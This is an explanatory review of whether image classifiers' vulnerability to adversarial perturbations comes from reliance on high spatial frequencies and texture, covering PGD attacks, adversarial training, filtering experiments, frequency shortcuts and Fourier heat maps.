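# Frequency and texture explanations of adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers

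## Spatial frequency, texture and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "school bus". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers called weights. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network misclassify it. In a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to see.

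One of several explanations for this weakness is that networks rely on fine detail and surface texture, which people pay little attention to, and that attacks work by altering these cues. In signal processing, any image is a sum of waves of brightness, and its fine detail is the part made of closely spaced waves, called high spatial frequencies. Researchers can measure how much of a perturbation lies in this part, or filter it out and test whether a network classifies images less accurately without it.

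### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described adversarial perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and for every network they studied, they found changes that were hard to see. On MNIST images of handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable for people, yet about half were still classified correctly. Many of the images made to fool one network also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate half of the data. This matters for the frequency explanation because it suggests that the vulnerability comes from something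 in the images that many networks learn, rather than from the accidents of a single training run.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size a perturbation may have. Researchers mostly measure this size with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an l2 budget can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, which gives steps of 1/255, and budgets are often multiples of that step. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) uses the customary l-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255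 for ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes that networks usually see at 224 by 224 pixels.

The two measures are easy to confuse. An ImageNet picture of that size has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 6.1. An l2 budget of 1 allows a change of less than one 8-bit step per value if spread evenly, or a change from zero to the maximum in a single value.

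*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. For example, if a unit multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of size 0.1 and adds up the results, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight moves the total by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. Shifting the inputs by the same amount in random directions moves the total by only around 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel. The gap widens with more inputs. This account does not involve frequency and leaves open what pattern the small changes form, which the frequency explanation addresses.

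Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the network's loss, the number that measures how wrong its answer is. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's reference attack. For an l-infinity budget, one step is

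xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct class, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether the loss rises or falls, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than the budget allows back to the nearest allowed value. For an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

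### Adversarial training and common corruptions

Standard training looks for weights that make the loss small on ordinary images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on perturbed images made against the network as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner problem is to find an attack perturbation, which PGD does approximately, and the outer problem is to train the model on the perturbed examples. The choice of training perturbation matters. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on their one-step attack, its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%.

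On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 95.2% for standard training. Its robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without its attack and budget. Later work has raised these 2017 numbers, but *TaFD* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the standard defence when the type of attack is known in advance. It works less well against a mixture of types, since gains on one often reduce robustness to another.

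Common corruptions are non-adversarial image degradations such as noise, blur, fog or lowered contrast. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the usual test, ImageNet-C, from 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five severities. They distinguished corruption robustness, which is average accuracy over degradations chosen without knowledge of the network, from adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the most damaging perturbation within the budget, tailored to that network. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Corruptions are still useful for studying frequency because each has a typical spectrum. Fog and lowered contrast mostly alter coarse variation, while noise alters both fine and coarse variation.

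### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. A sky that fades slowly from top to bottom has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a cloth seen close up has a high one. Spatial frequency is measured in cycles per image or, in studies of human vision, cycles per degree of visual angle. Moving twice as far from a picture doubles its cycles per degree but doesn't change its cycles per image. One cycle needs at least two pixels, one bright and one dark, so an image 224 pixels wide can show at most 112 cycles. A pattern too fine for the pixels sampling it appears as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave and 56 to 112 is the next.

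The discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each wave an image contains. For a row of four pixels x[0] to x[3] it computes four coefficients,

X[k] = Σₙ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/4), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

| Pixels | X[0] (no variation) | X[1] (one cycle) | X[2] (two cycles) | X[3] (mirror of X[1]) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
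| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The flat row contains only the lowest frequency, and the row that flips at every pixel contains only the highest frequency that four pixels can represent. The last row is twice the flat row plus the flipping row, and the transform recovers both parts. Coefficients are generally complex numbers, whose size gives a wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase, or position. For photographs, the waves run in all directions, and plots of the transform usually put the low frequencies in the centre.

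Filtering deletes some coefficients and transforms the rest back. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse variation, so the row 3, 1, 3, 1 becomes 2, 2, 2, 2 when only X[0] is left. A high-pass filter keeps the fine variation and returns 1, −1, 1, −1. On a photograph, the low-pass result looks blurred, while the high-pass result shows faint edges and grain that are often invisible until the contrast is raised.

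Some studies instead use the discrete cosine transform, a closely related transform that builds the image from cosines alone and uses no complex numbers. JPEG applies it to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a block that straddles a sharp edge has 83.1% of its energy (the sum of its squared coefficients) in the four lowest-frequency coefficients out of 64. JPEG saves space by rounding many of the other coefficients to zero, which people barely notice.

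Natural images in general also have more power at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) analysed six photographs, taken in England and Greece, of scenes without buildings or roads. Amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, so power, the square of amplitude, fell roughly as 1/f². By that rule, a wave at 56 cycles per image has an eighth of the amplitude and a sixty-fourth of the power of a wave at 7 cycles. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) plots the same kind of decline for CIFAR-10.

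Field also pointed out that each octave of an image contains roughly equal energy, because the number of waves in an octave grows as f², which cancels the fall in power per wave. The common statement that natural images have their energy at low frequencies is therefore misleading unless it refers to individual waves.

The decline also affects what "high-frequency" means for a perturbation. Random pixel noise has equal energy, on average, at every frequency, so it is negligible relative to a photograph's strong low frequencies but much more substantial relative to its weak high ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses "high" and "low" in this relative sense. Maiya and colleagues instead divide a block's 64 cosine frequencies near the middle and call the upper part high. Two papers can disagree about whether a perturbation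 is high-frequency partly because they define the term differently.

### The explanation as a chain of five claims

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) gives a frequency explanation for the vulnerability of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. It argues that human perception relies on low-frequency content such as shape, while CLIP gives disproportionate weight to middle and high frequencies, and that attacks concentrate there because small changes to those frequencies have the most effect. The texture explanation is similar but focuses on surface pattern instead of high frequency. These overlap but are not the same, since the stripes of a zebra that fills the frame are texture but quite coarse. Researchers test for reliance on texture separately by measuring shape bias, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

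Both versions bundle together several claims:

1. Images contain signals that predict the class and that people barely perceive.
2. Networks use these signals.
3. Adversarial perturbations act through them.
4. Robust training moves networks away from them.
5. Moving a network away from them makes it robust.

Each claim needs its own test, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the next.

Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures after severe high-pass filtering and got accuracy above 50% from content that is nearly invisible to people. But those networks had nothing else to learn from, and a network trained on whole photographs might ignore this content. Testing that requires removing the fine detail from images given to a network that learned from complete ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) does this with a circular low-pass filter of varying radius and concludes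 that some predictions rest entirely on high-frequency patterns. On another group of images, all classified correctly before filtering, accuracy was still 85.1% after a filter removed everything beyond a radius of 50 on a 224-by-224 spectrum. Reliance on fine detail seems to vary a good deal from one set of images to another.

Even if a network uses fine detail, an attack need not exploit it, because PGD follows whatever raises the loss, and the network may be just as fragile to coarse variation. Researchers study this in two ways. One is to compute the spectrum of finished perturbations, as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) does for twenty-step PGD. The other is to confine the attack to one frequency band and see whether it still works. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this on models that process images and text together, with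 a budget of 8/255, and found that low-frequency and high-frequency attacks both succeeded. The second method is more informative, since a spectrum shows only the frequencies an unrestricted attack used, and others might have worked too. Under l-infinity budgets, however, the confinement is imperfect because, as Maiya and colleagues note, the sign function in the PGD step turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content.

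Testing the claim about robust training requires comparing adversarially trained networks with standard ones, and the result may depend on the dataset. Even a clear shift towards low frequencies would not show what causes the robustness, because adversarial training changes many things in a network at once. The shift could produce the robustness, accompany it, or follow from it.

Settling the last claim requires changing a network's frequency reliance by some other means and then attacking it. Results from Yin and colleagues suggest that this change may bring little robustness. Their standard networks were sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker barred from high frequencies should easily find errors at lower ones. They used this to explain why defences based on JPEG compression had failed. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness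 advantages* (2026) runs this test by building networks biased towards particular spatial frequencies and measuring how much robustness the bias brings.

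## Predictive image content that people barely see

Many experiments support the first claim in the chain, that images contain predictive signals people barely perceive. The second claim, that networks use these signals, is harder to test because a network trained on whole photographs can usually get the same answer from any of several cues.

### Accuracy on filtered test images

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked why convolutional networks classify new photographs very well yet are fooled by tiny perturbations. These networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, scan a picture with small learned filters. Jo and Bengio suspected that the networks rely on superficial statistics that training and test images share.

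To test this, they needed images that look much the same to people but have different statistics. They made one set with a low-pass filter, which deleted every frequency more than 11 steps from the centre of CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 spectrum. They made another by deleting about 10% of all frequencies, chosen at random but the same for every image. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and measured each network's error on every version.

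| Training images | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three together | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

Removing the finest detail from the images more than quadrupled the standard network's errors. The network trained on low-pass images did almost as well as the standard network did on unfiltered photographs, so the coarse content is nearly enough for the task. Yet the standard network apparently did not rely on it alone. Depth made little difference, as a 92-layer network had an error of 25.75% on the low-pass images.

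The experiment has two weaknesses. Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the filtered objects were still recognisable and did not measure how well people classify them. Also, a filter with a sharp cut-off leaves faint ripples beside edges. These ripples were not in the training images, so they may cause some of the extra errors, rather than the missing detail.

### Splitting an image at a radius

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested both halves of the spectrum. They take the Fourier transform z of an image x, with the lowest frequency at the centre, and choose a radius r. Transforming the two parts of z back separately gives two images:

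x_low = F⁻¹(coefficients of z at distance r or less from the centre)

x_high = F⁻¹(coefficients of z farther away than r)

x_low and x_high add up to the original image. With r = 12 on CIFAR-10, x_low can look almost identical to the original, while x_high is mostly black.

They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then showed it both parts. In eight examples from the test set, it classified the original and the nearly black x_high correctly but misclassified the recognisable x_low. The lead author, Haohan Wang (2020), wrote in a blog post with the same title that the effect appears in only about 600 images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, 10,000 of them for testing.

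If a network classifies x correctly and x_low wrongly, an attacker can fool it by deleting the high-frequency part of x, as long as the distance between the two images is within the attack's budget. But this distance is often large. In a 32-pixel-wide picture that is half black and half white, removing all frequencies beyond r = 12 changes the pixels beside the edge by 0.125, or about 32/255. That is four times the usual budget of 8/255, so the deletion stays within that budget only where edges are faint.

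The same paper also compares training on true labels with training on shuffled ones. Networks can fit a training set even after researchers reassign its labels at random, but they have to memorise individual images to do so. Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on true labels for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and another on shuffled labels, which needed 300 epochs to reach a similar training accuracy. During training, they tested both networks on low-pass versions of the training images. The network trained on true labels classified around 40% of the very blurred r = 4 images correctly after one epoch, while the one trained on shuffled labels barely learned to classify them at all.

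Their explanation is that shuffling the labels breaks their link to coarse content, so favouring coarse content over fine no longer helps a network that has to memorise. With true labels, the network learns coarse content first and picks up fine detail later, which raises its training accuracy further. They conjecture that coarse patterns reduce the loss fastest, and so are learned first, because the labels were chosen by people, who see mostly coarse patterns.

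To check this, they trained new networks on only one part of each image and tested them on the original test set.

| Radius r | Test accuracy after training on x_low | Test accuracy after training on x_high |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Random guessing gives 10%, so the networks trained on fine detail learned almost nothing that carried over to the original images, though they fitted over 93% of their training images. The test is harsh, however, because the original images contain strong low-frequency waves that these networks had never seen, and these waves could mask a fine signal that the networks had learned.

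Wang argues that nothing in ordinary training stops a network from using any signal that lowers the loss. He doesn't claim that networks favor high frequencies. High-frequency content is therefore one candidate for what other researchers call non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Signal in a band and use of that band

Yin and colleagues avoided the mismatch between training and test images by applying the same filter to both. Accuracy on high-pass ImageNet pictures was above 50%, even though the remaining detail was so faint that they had to rescale the pixels to display it. With severe low-pass filtering, accuracy was still above 30% on pictures that look like blobs of colour. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%, so both ends of the spectrum contain information about the class. Accuracy fell much faster as they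 removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones.

A network trained on whole photographs may not use both low and high frequencies, even if each is predictive. Suppose every picture of a panda contained both the animal's outline and a faint grain from the zoo's camera. A network trained on the grain alone would learn to recognise pandas from it. A network trained on the full pictures might use the outline, the grain or both, and we can't infer which from the first network's accuracy.

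This kind of overlap is common in real data. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes networks trained to identify which large image collection a picture came from. The networks did this nearly as well from only the high-pass or only the low-pass part of the images as from the unfiltered images.

Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, trained an ordinary network on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images and filtered only the test images. Accuracy on high-pass images was 43.2% with a cut-off radius of 10, 27.2% at 12, 14.3% at 14, and about chance level at 16. They conclude that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

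Lin and colleagues also varied how informative the high frequencies were. They used learned filters to strengthen these frequencies in two datasets, one with a different set of filters for each class and one with the same filters for every class. On high-pass images at radius 12, networks trained with class-specific filters reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 15.5% for those trained with shared filters and 27.2% for those trained on unaltered data. Networks evidently can learn fine detail when it predicts the class, but strengthening it is not enough to make them use it.

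The pattern is similar in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Wang and colleagues split a detector's test images into low- and high-frequency parts at r = 128. The detector's mean average precision fell from 35.6% on the original images to 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. In 1,684 images, however, it recognised some objects better without the fine detail.

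All of these tests have the same problem as Jo and Bengio's, because filtered images are unfamiliar to the network. A network may therefore do poorly on x_high alone even if it uses fine detail when the rest of the picture is present, and it may make errors on x_low even if the missing detail wasn't decisive. The two tests agree that ordinary networks use some fine detail but depend more on coarser content, and this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

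### Image frequency and function frequency

Lin and colleagues also tracked the order in which the network learned frequencies by measuring how strongly the loss responded to each frequency band at each epoch. The response peaked at low frequencies first and moved to high ones within about 20 epochs. Altering the spectrum of the training images changed the early order, which suggests that this order comes from the data and is not fixed by the network.

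*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) supports this with an experiment on four datasets of artificial images, each with four classes. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single frequency band, which differed between datasets. ResNet-18 always learned that class first, even when the band was the highest one.

This does not contradict the well-known "spectral bias" of neural networks, which concerns the frequency of the function a network learns, or how quickly its output changes as its input changes, rather than the frequencies in an image. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as strong.

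An image with four pixels shows that function frequency and spatial frequency are independent. Consider these functions:

f(x) = x[0] − x[1] + x[2] − x[3]

g(x) = sin(100 · (x[0] + x[1] + x[2] + x[3]))

The function f depends only on the highest spatial frequency, the pattern that flips at every pixel, but its output changes at a constant rate, so f is very smooth. The function g depends only on overall brightness, the lowest spatial frequency, and its output rises and falls rapidly as the image gets brighter. A network biased towards smooth functions could easily learn f but would have difficulty learning g.

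*Frequency Principle* (2019) reports the same low-to-high order of learning but states that this order does not concern image frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) adds that the order in which spatial frequencies are learned depends on the dataset and need not run from low to high. Spectral bias is therefore no evidence against reliance on fine image detail. Function frequency is separately connected to adversarial perturbations, since a function with strong high frequencies can change a lot after a small change to its input.

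The two frequencies can still interact in practice. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, blurred the training labels of CIFAR-10 by an amount that followed a wave,

S(x) = α · (1 + sin(2πf · ⟨x, F_k⟩))

Here F_k is a pattern of spatial frequency k, ⟨x, F_k⟩ measures how much of it the image x contains, α sets the strength of the blurring, and f sets the function frequency. With f held constant, networks fitted the wave most easily when k was low but not zero. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not determine whether this comes from the abundance of low frequencies in natural images, from convolution, or from both.

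### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Shunxin Wang's group introduced the idea in a 2022 workshop paper, using a search whose results depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies. In 2023, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from images of a class, ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose, and kept the top 5%. They then filtered the test images of every class to keep only those frequencies. If a network still recognises zebras from the top frequencies for zebras, and also labels many other images filtered this way as zebras, it probably associates those frequencies with the class.

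With the zebra filter applied, a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still classified 80% of zebras correctly and misclassified 12% of other images as zebras. For container ships, the figures were 54% and 19%. The zebra shortcut was mostly texture, and the network confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. Shortcuts can also involve shape. After training that replaced object textures to emphasise shape, the network acquired a strong shortcut for Siamese cats, recognising 98% of them and misclassifying 55% of other images as Siamese cats.

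Removing single frequencies misses those that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, instead sampled random groups of frequencies and refined the best ones in six stages, keeping 60% each time, until about 5% of the spectrum was left. This made the search fast enough for networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the number of classes in which each network recognised more than a stated share of the images from that 5% alone. ViT-b is a transformer, which compares patches of an image with one another, and CCT combines a transformer with convolution.

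| Network | Classes above 10% | Classes above 50% | Classes above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-b | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Shortcuts are thus common, but few are strong. In the most extreme case, ResNet18 recognised 66% of window screens in complete photographs and 94% after filtering, so the content that filtering removed had been hurting recognition.

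In the 2025 results, classes with shortcuts did worse than others on drawings, cartoons and other renditions, which lack the usual textures, but better under a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. The researchers suggest that such small perturbations hardly alter textures. The result under attack is weak evidence of real robustness, because the shortcut classes were also easier without any attack and PGD is a much harder test. Still, the simplest texture explanation predicts that these classes would do worse under attack.

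### Large pretrained models

Recent tests on much larger models also found useful information at both low and high frequencies. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP and the similar SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal features, using only image content at 32 cycles per image and above. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 56.1% for DINOv3, 49.5% for DINOv2, 44.7% for SigLIP and 36.7% for CLIP. The models' features therefore retain fine detail, but because the added classifier had nothing else to use, the test doesn't show how much that detail matters for whole images.

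Filtering only the test images gives more direct evidence. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), removing high frequencies raised shape bias in almost all the models tested, including several versions of CLIP, so their answers must have depended partly on the detail the filter removed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* describes a similar test on models that answer questions about images. Removing either low or high frequencies could change the answer, and the model's preference for its original answer usually shrank gradually before the answer changed.

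Low frequencies can also mislead a classifier. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines tasks such as recognising types of ground, where texture is the proper cue and coarse variation can be a shortcut. DINOv2 relied on such shortcuts, though much less than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. DINOv3, which is roughly ten times larger than DINOv2, mostly avoided them. CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply when low frequencies were removed, possibly because captions describe objects in broad terms and so train a model to recognise their coarse appearance.

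## Measuring which frequencies disturb a network

Filtering tests whether a network can still classify an image with part of it removed. Another experiment adds a wave of one spatial frequency to intact images and counts the network's errors. Repeating this for every frequency gives a Fourier heat map, a plot of the error rate under each wave. Tsuzuku and Sato published an early version in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), and several later studies follow the version by Yin and colleagues.

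### How a Fourier heat map works

The procedure of Yin and colleagues has five steps:

1. Pick a frequency (i, j), which means i cycles across the image and j cycles down it.
2. Build the wave U(i, j) with that frequency, scaled so that its l2 length is 1.
3. Add the wave to each test image X, which gives X + r · v · U(i, j). The sign r is +1 or −1 at random, and v is the same for every frequency.
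4. Record the share of these images that the network misclassifies.
5. Repeat for all (i, j), and colour each point of the spectrum by its error rate.

In a row of four pixels, the two-cycle wave is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and the one-cycle wave is about 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0. Both have l2 length 1, but the one-cycle wave has a larger maximum change per pixel, so the choice of norm affects the map. Yin and colleagues fix the l2 length. Tsuzuku and Sato limit the largest change to any pixel, and they count changed predictions instead of errors.

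The waves are large compared with adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used v = 4 in each colour channel, which changes a typical pixel by 0.125 when spread over 1,024 pixels. That is about 32/255, four times the usual adversarial budget. But the waves are not fitted to the image or the network, so a heat map measures average performance under large, untargeted changes.

Waves are a natural choice because a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position, turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, possibly stronger, weaker or shifted. For example, one filter subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, with the last pixel wrapping round to the first. It turns the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 into 2, −2, 2, −2 and the flat row 1, 1, 1, 1 into zeros. Measured by Euclidean norm, no input of the same size produces a larger output than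 the alternating row.

Tsuzuku and Sato proved a general version of this. In any stack of convolutions without nonlinear steps or downsampling, a wave of a single frequency is among the inputs that change the output most. Real networks have both nonlinear steps and downsampling, so the proof only suggests which perturbations to test. On ImageNet, they added the same wave to every image, changing no pixel by more than 10/255. The wave changed 35% to 50% of predictions across four networks, while random noise under the same limit changed 8% to 12%. On all their datasets, changing a single pixel by the maximum amount had almost no effect.

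The two groups' apparent disagreement about ImageNet may come partly from how much of the spectrum Yin and colleagues plotted. Tsuzuku and Sato found networks most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones, while Yin and colleagues describe a standard network as highly sensitive to all but the lowest. Their main ImageNet map shows only the central 63-by-63 square of a 224-by-224 spectrum. The map stops at 31 cycles per image in each direction, so most of what looks high in it would be low or middle on the full spectrum.

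Researchers still use heat maps and sometimes reduce them to a single number. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) averages the loss of performance over all frequencies of a CIFAR-10 map and also reports separate averages for low frequencies (|i| + |j| at most 8) and the rest. Only 145 of the 1,024 points count as low, so high frequencies outweigh low ones by about six to one in the overall average, and a network could improve that average while becoming much more fragile to coarse changes.

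### Noise training, adversarial training and corruptions

Yin and colleagues compared heat maps for three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The first had standard training, the second had adversarial training, and the third trained on images with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel independently by a random amount. Adversarial training and noise training both made the network much less sensitive to high-frequency waves but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones.

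Random noise confined to one part of the spectrum produced the same pattern. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others, but with high-frequency noise it did far worse than both.

This suggested an explanation for a puzzling earlier result. Both kinds of training had improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on images with fog or lowered contrast. Fog and lowered contrast mostly alter coarse variation. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, averaged over five levels of severity. AutoAugment trains a network on a mixture of different image transformations.

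| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Lowered contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| Mean corruption error | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

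The mean corruption error compares a network with a baseline, here the standard network. It is the network's error rate on each corruption divided by the baseline's, averaged over all corruptions and multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better.

Adversarial training does worse than the baseline by this measure (108) even though its average accuracy is higher. This happens because the ratios give a lot of weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. On brightened images, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6. On shot noise it cut the rate from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.53. The brightness result therefore more than cancels the shot noise result, although the number of misclassified images changed less.

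To test the frequency explanation across all the corruptions, Yin and colleagues computed how much of the change each one makes is high-frequency:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Here C(X) is the corrupted image and H is a high-pass filter. Noise training and adversarial training tended to help more when this share was higher. The filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 frequencies, so "high" covers most of the spectrum, and pure pixel noise would have a share of about 71%.

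Both kinds of training change more than which frequencies a network relies on, so a better test used a fixed filter in front of an otherwise standard network during training and testing. A low-pass filter raised accuracy from 68% to 74% on shot noise and from 73% to 89% on Gaussian blur, but lowered it from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on lowered contrast. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, though much more on shot noise (to 54%) than on fog (to 88%). In this experiment, limiting the frequencies a network receives was enough to produce the trade-off.

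AutoAugment largely avoided the trade-off. Its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on ordinary images, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those. It still beat standard training on every corruption except pixelation. However, its heat map was worse than the standard network's at some frequencies.

Later results also show that the trade-off depends on how the network is trained. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) confirms that adversarial training with an l-infinity budget can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on images with fog or lowered contrast. But *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training improves accuracy on common corruptions if the budget is well chosen. The score of 108 therefore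 applies to one network and one budget.

Training on noise does not always reduce accuracy on fog. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added noise to one square patch of each training image and left the rest clean. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on shot noise rose from 21.3% to 45.7%, while accuracy on fog and lowered contrast each rose by about two percentage points. The clean part of each image may have kept the network using some fine detail.

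A bias towards low frequencies doesn't always help with noise. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the early layers of a network to respond similarly to an image and its blurred version, then tested the network on CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy on blurred images rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy on fog and lowered contrast fell slightly, as the frequency explanation predicts. But average accuracy on noise also fell, from 51.5% to 49.6%, almost entirely because of impulse noise.

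### The fog-noise experiment

If the frequencies of a corruption determined which training helps against it, then training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog typically changes each frequency and built random noise to match:

fog noise = Σ g(i, j) · U(i, j), summed over all frequencies

Each g(i, j) is an independent random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size equal to the strength of fog at frequency (i, j). They trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on the benchmark's simulated fog.

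| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy fell at every severity, and most at the highest, even though the new network's heat map showed greater robustness to low-frequency waves. A network's heat map can therefore improve in the band where a corruption is strongest while its accuracy on that corruption falls.

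An average spectrum gives the typical strength of the change at each frequency. It leaves out the phase of each wave, and therefore how the waves line up with each other and with the image. For example, halving the contrast of a row of pixels with values 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 gives 0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, a change of −0.15, 0.15, −0.15, 0.15. Noise with the same spectrum is as likely to add the opposite change, which raises the contrast and gives 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05.

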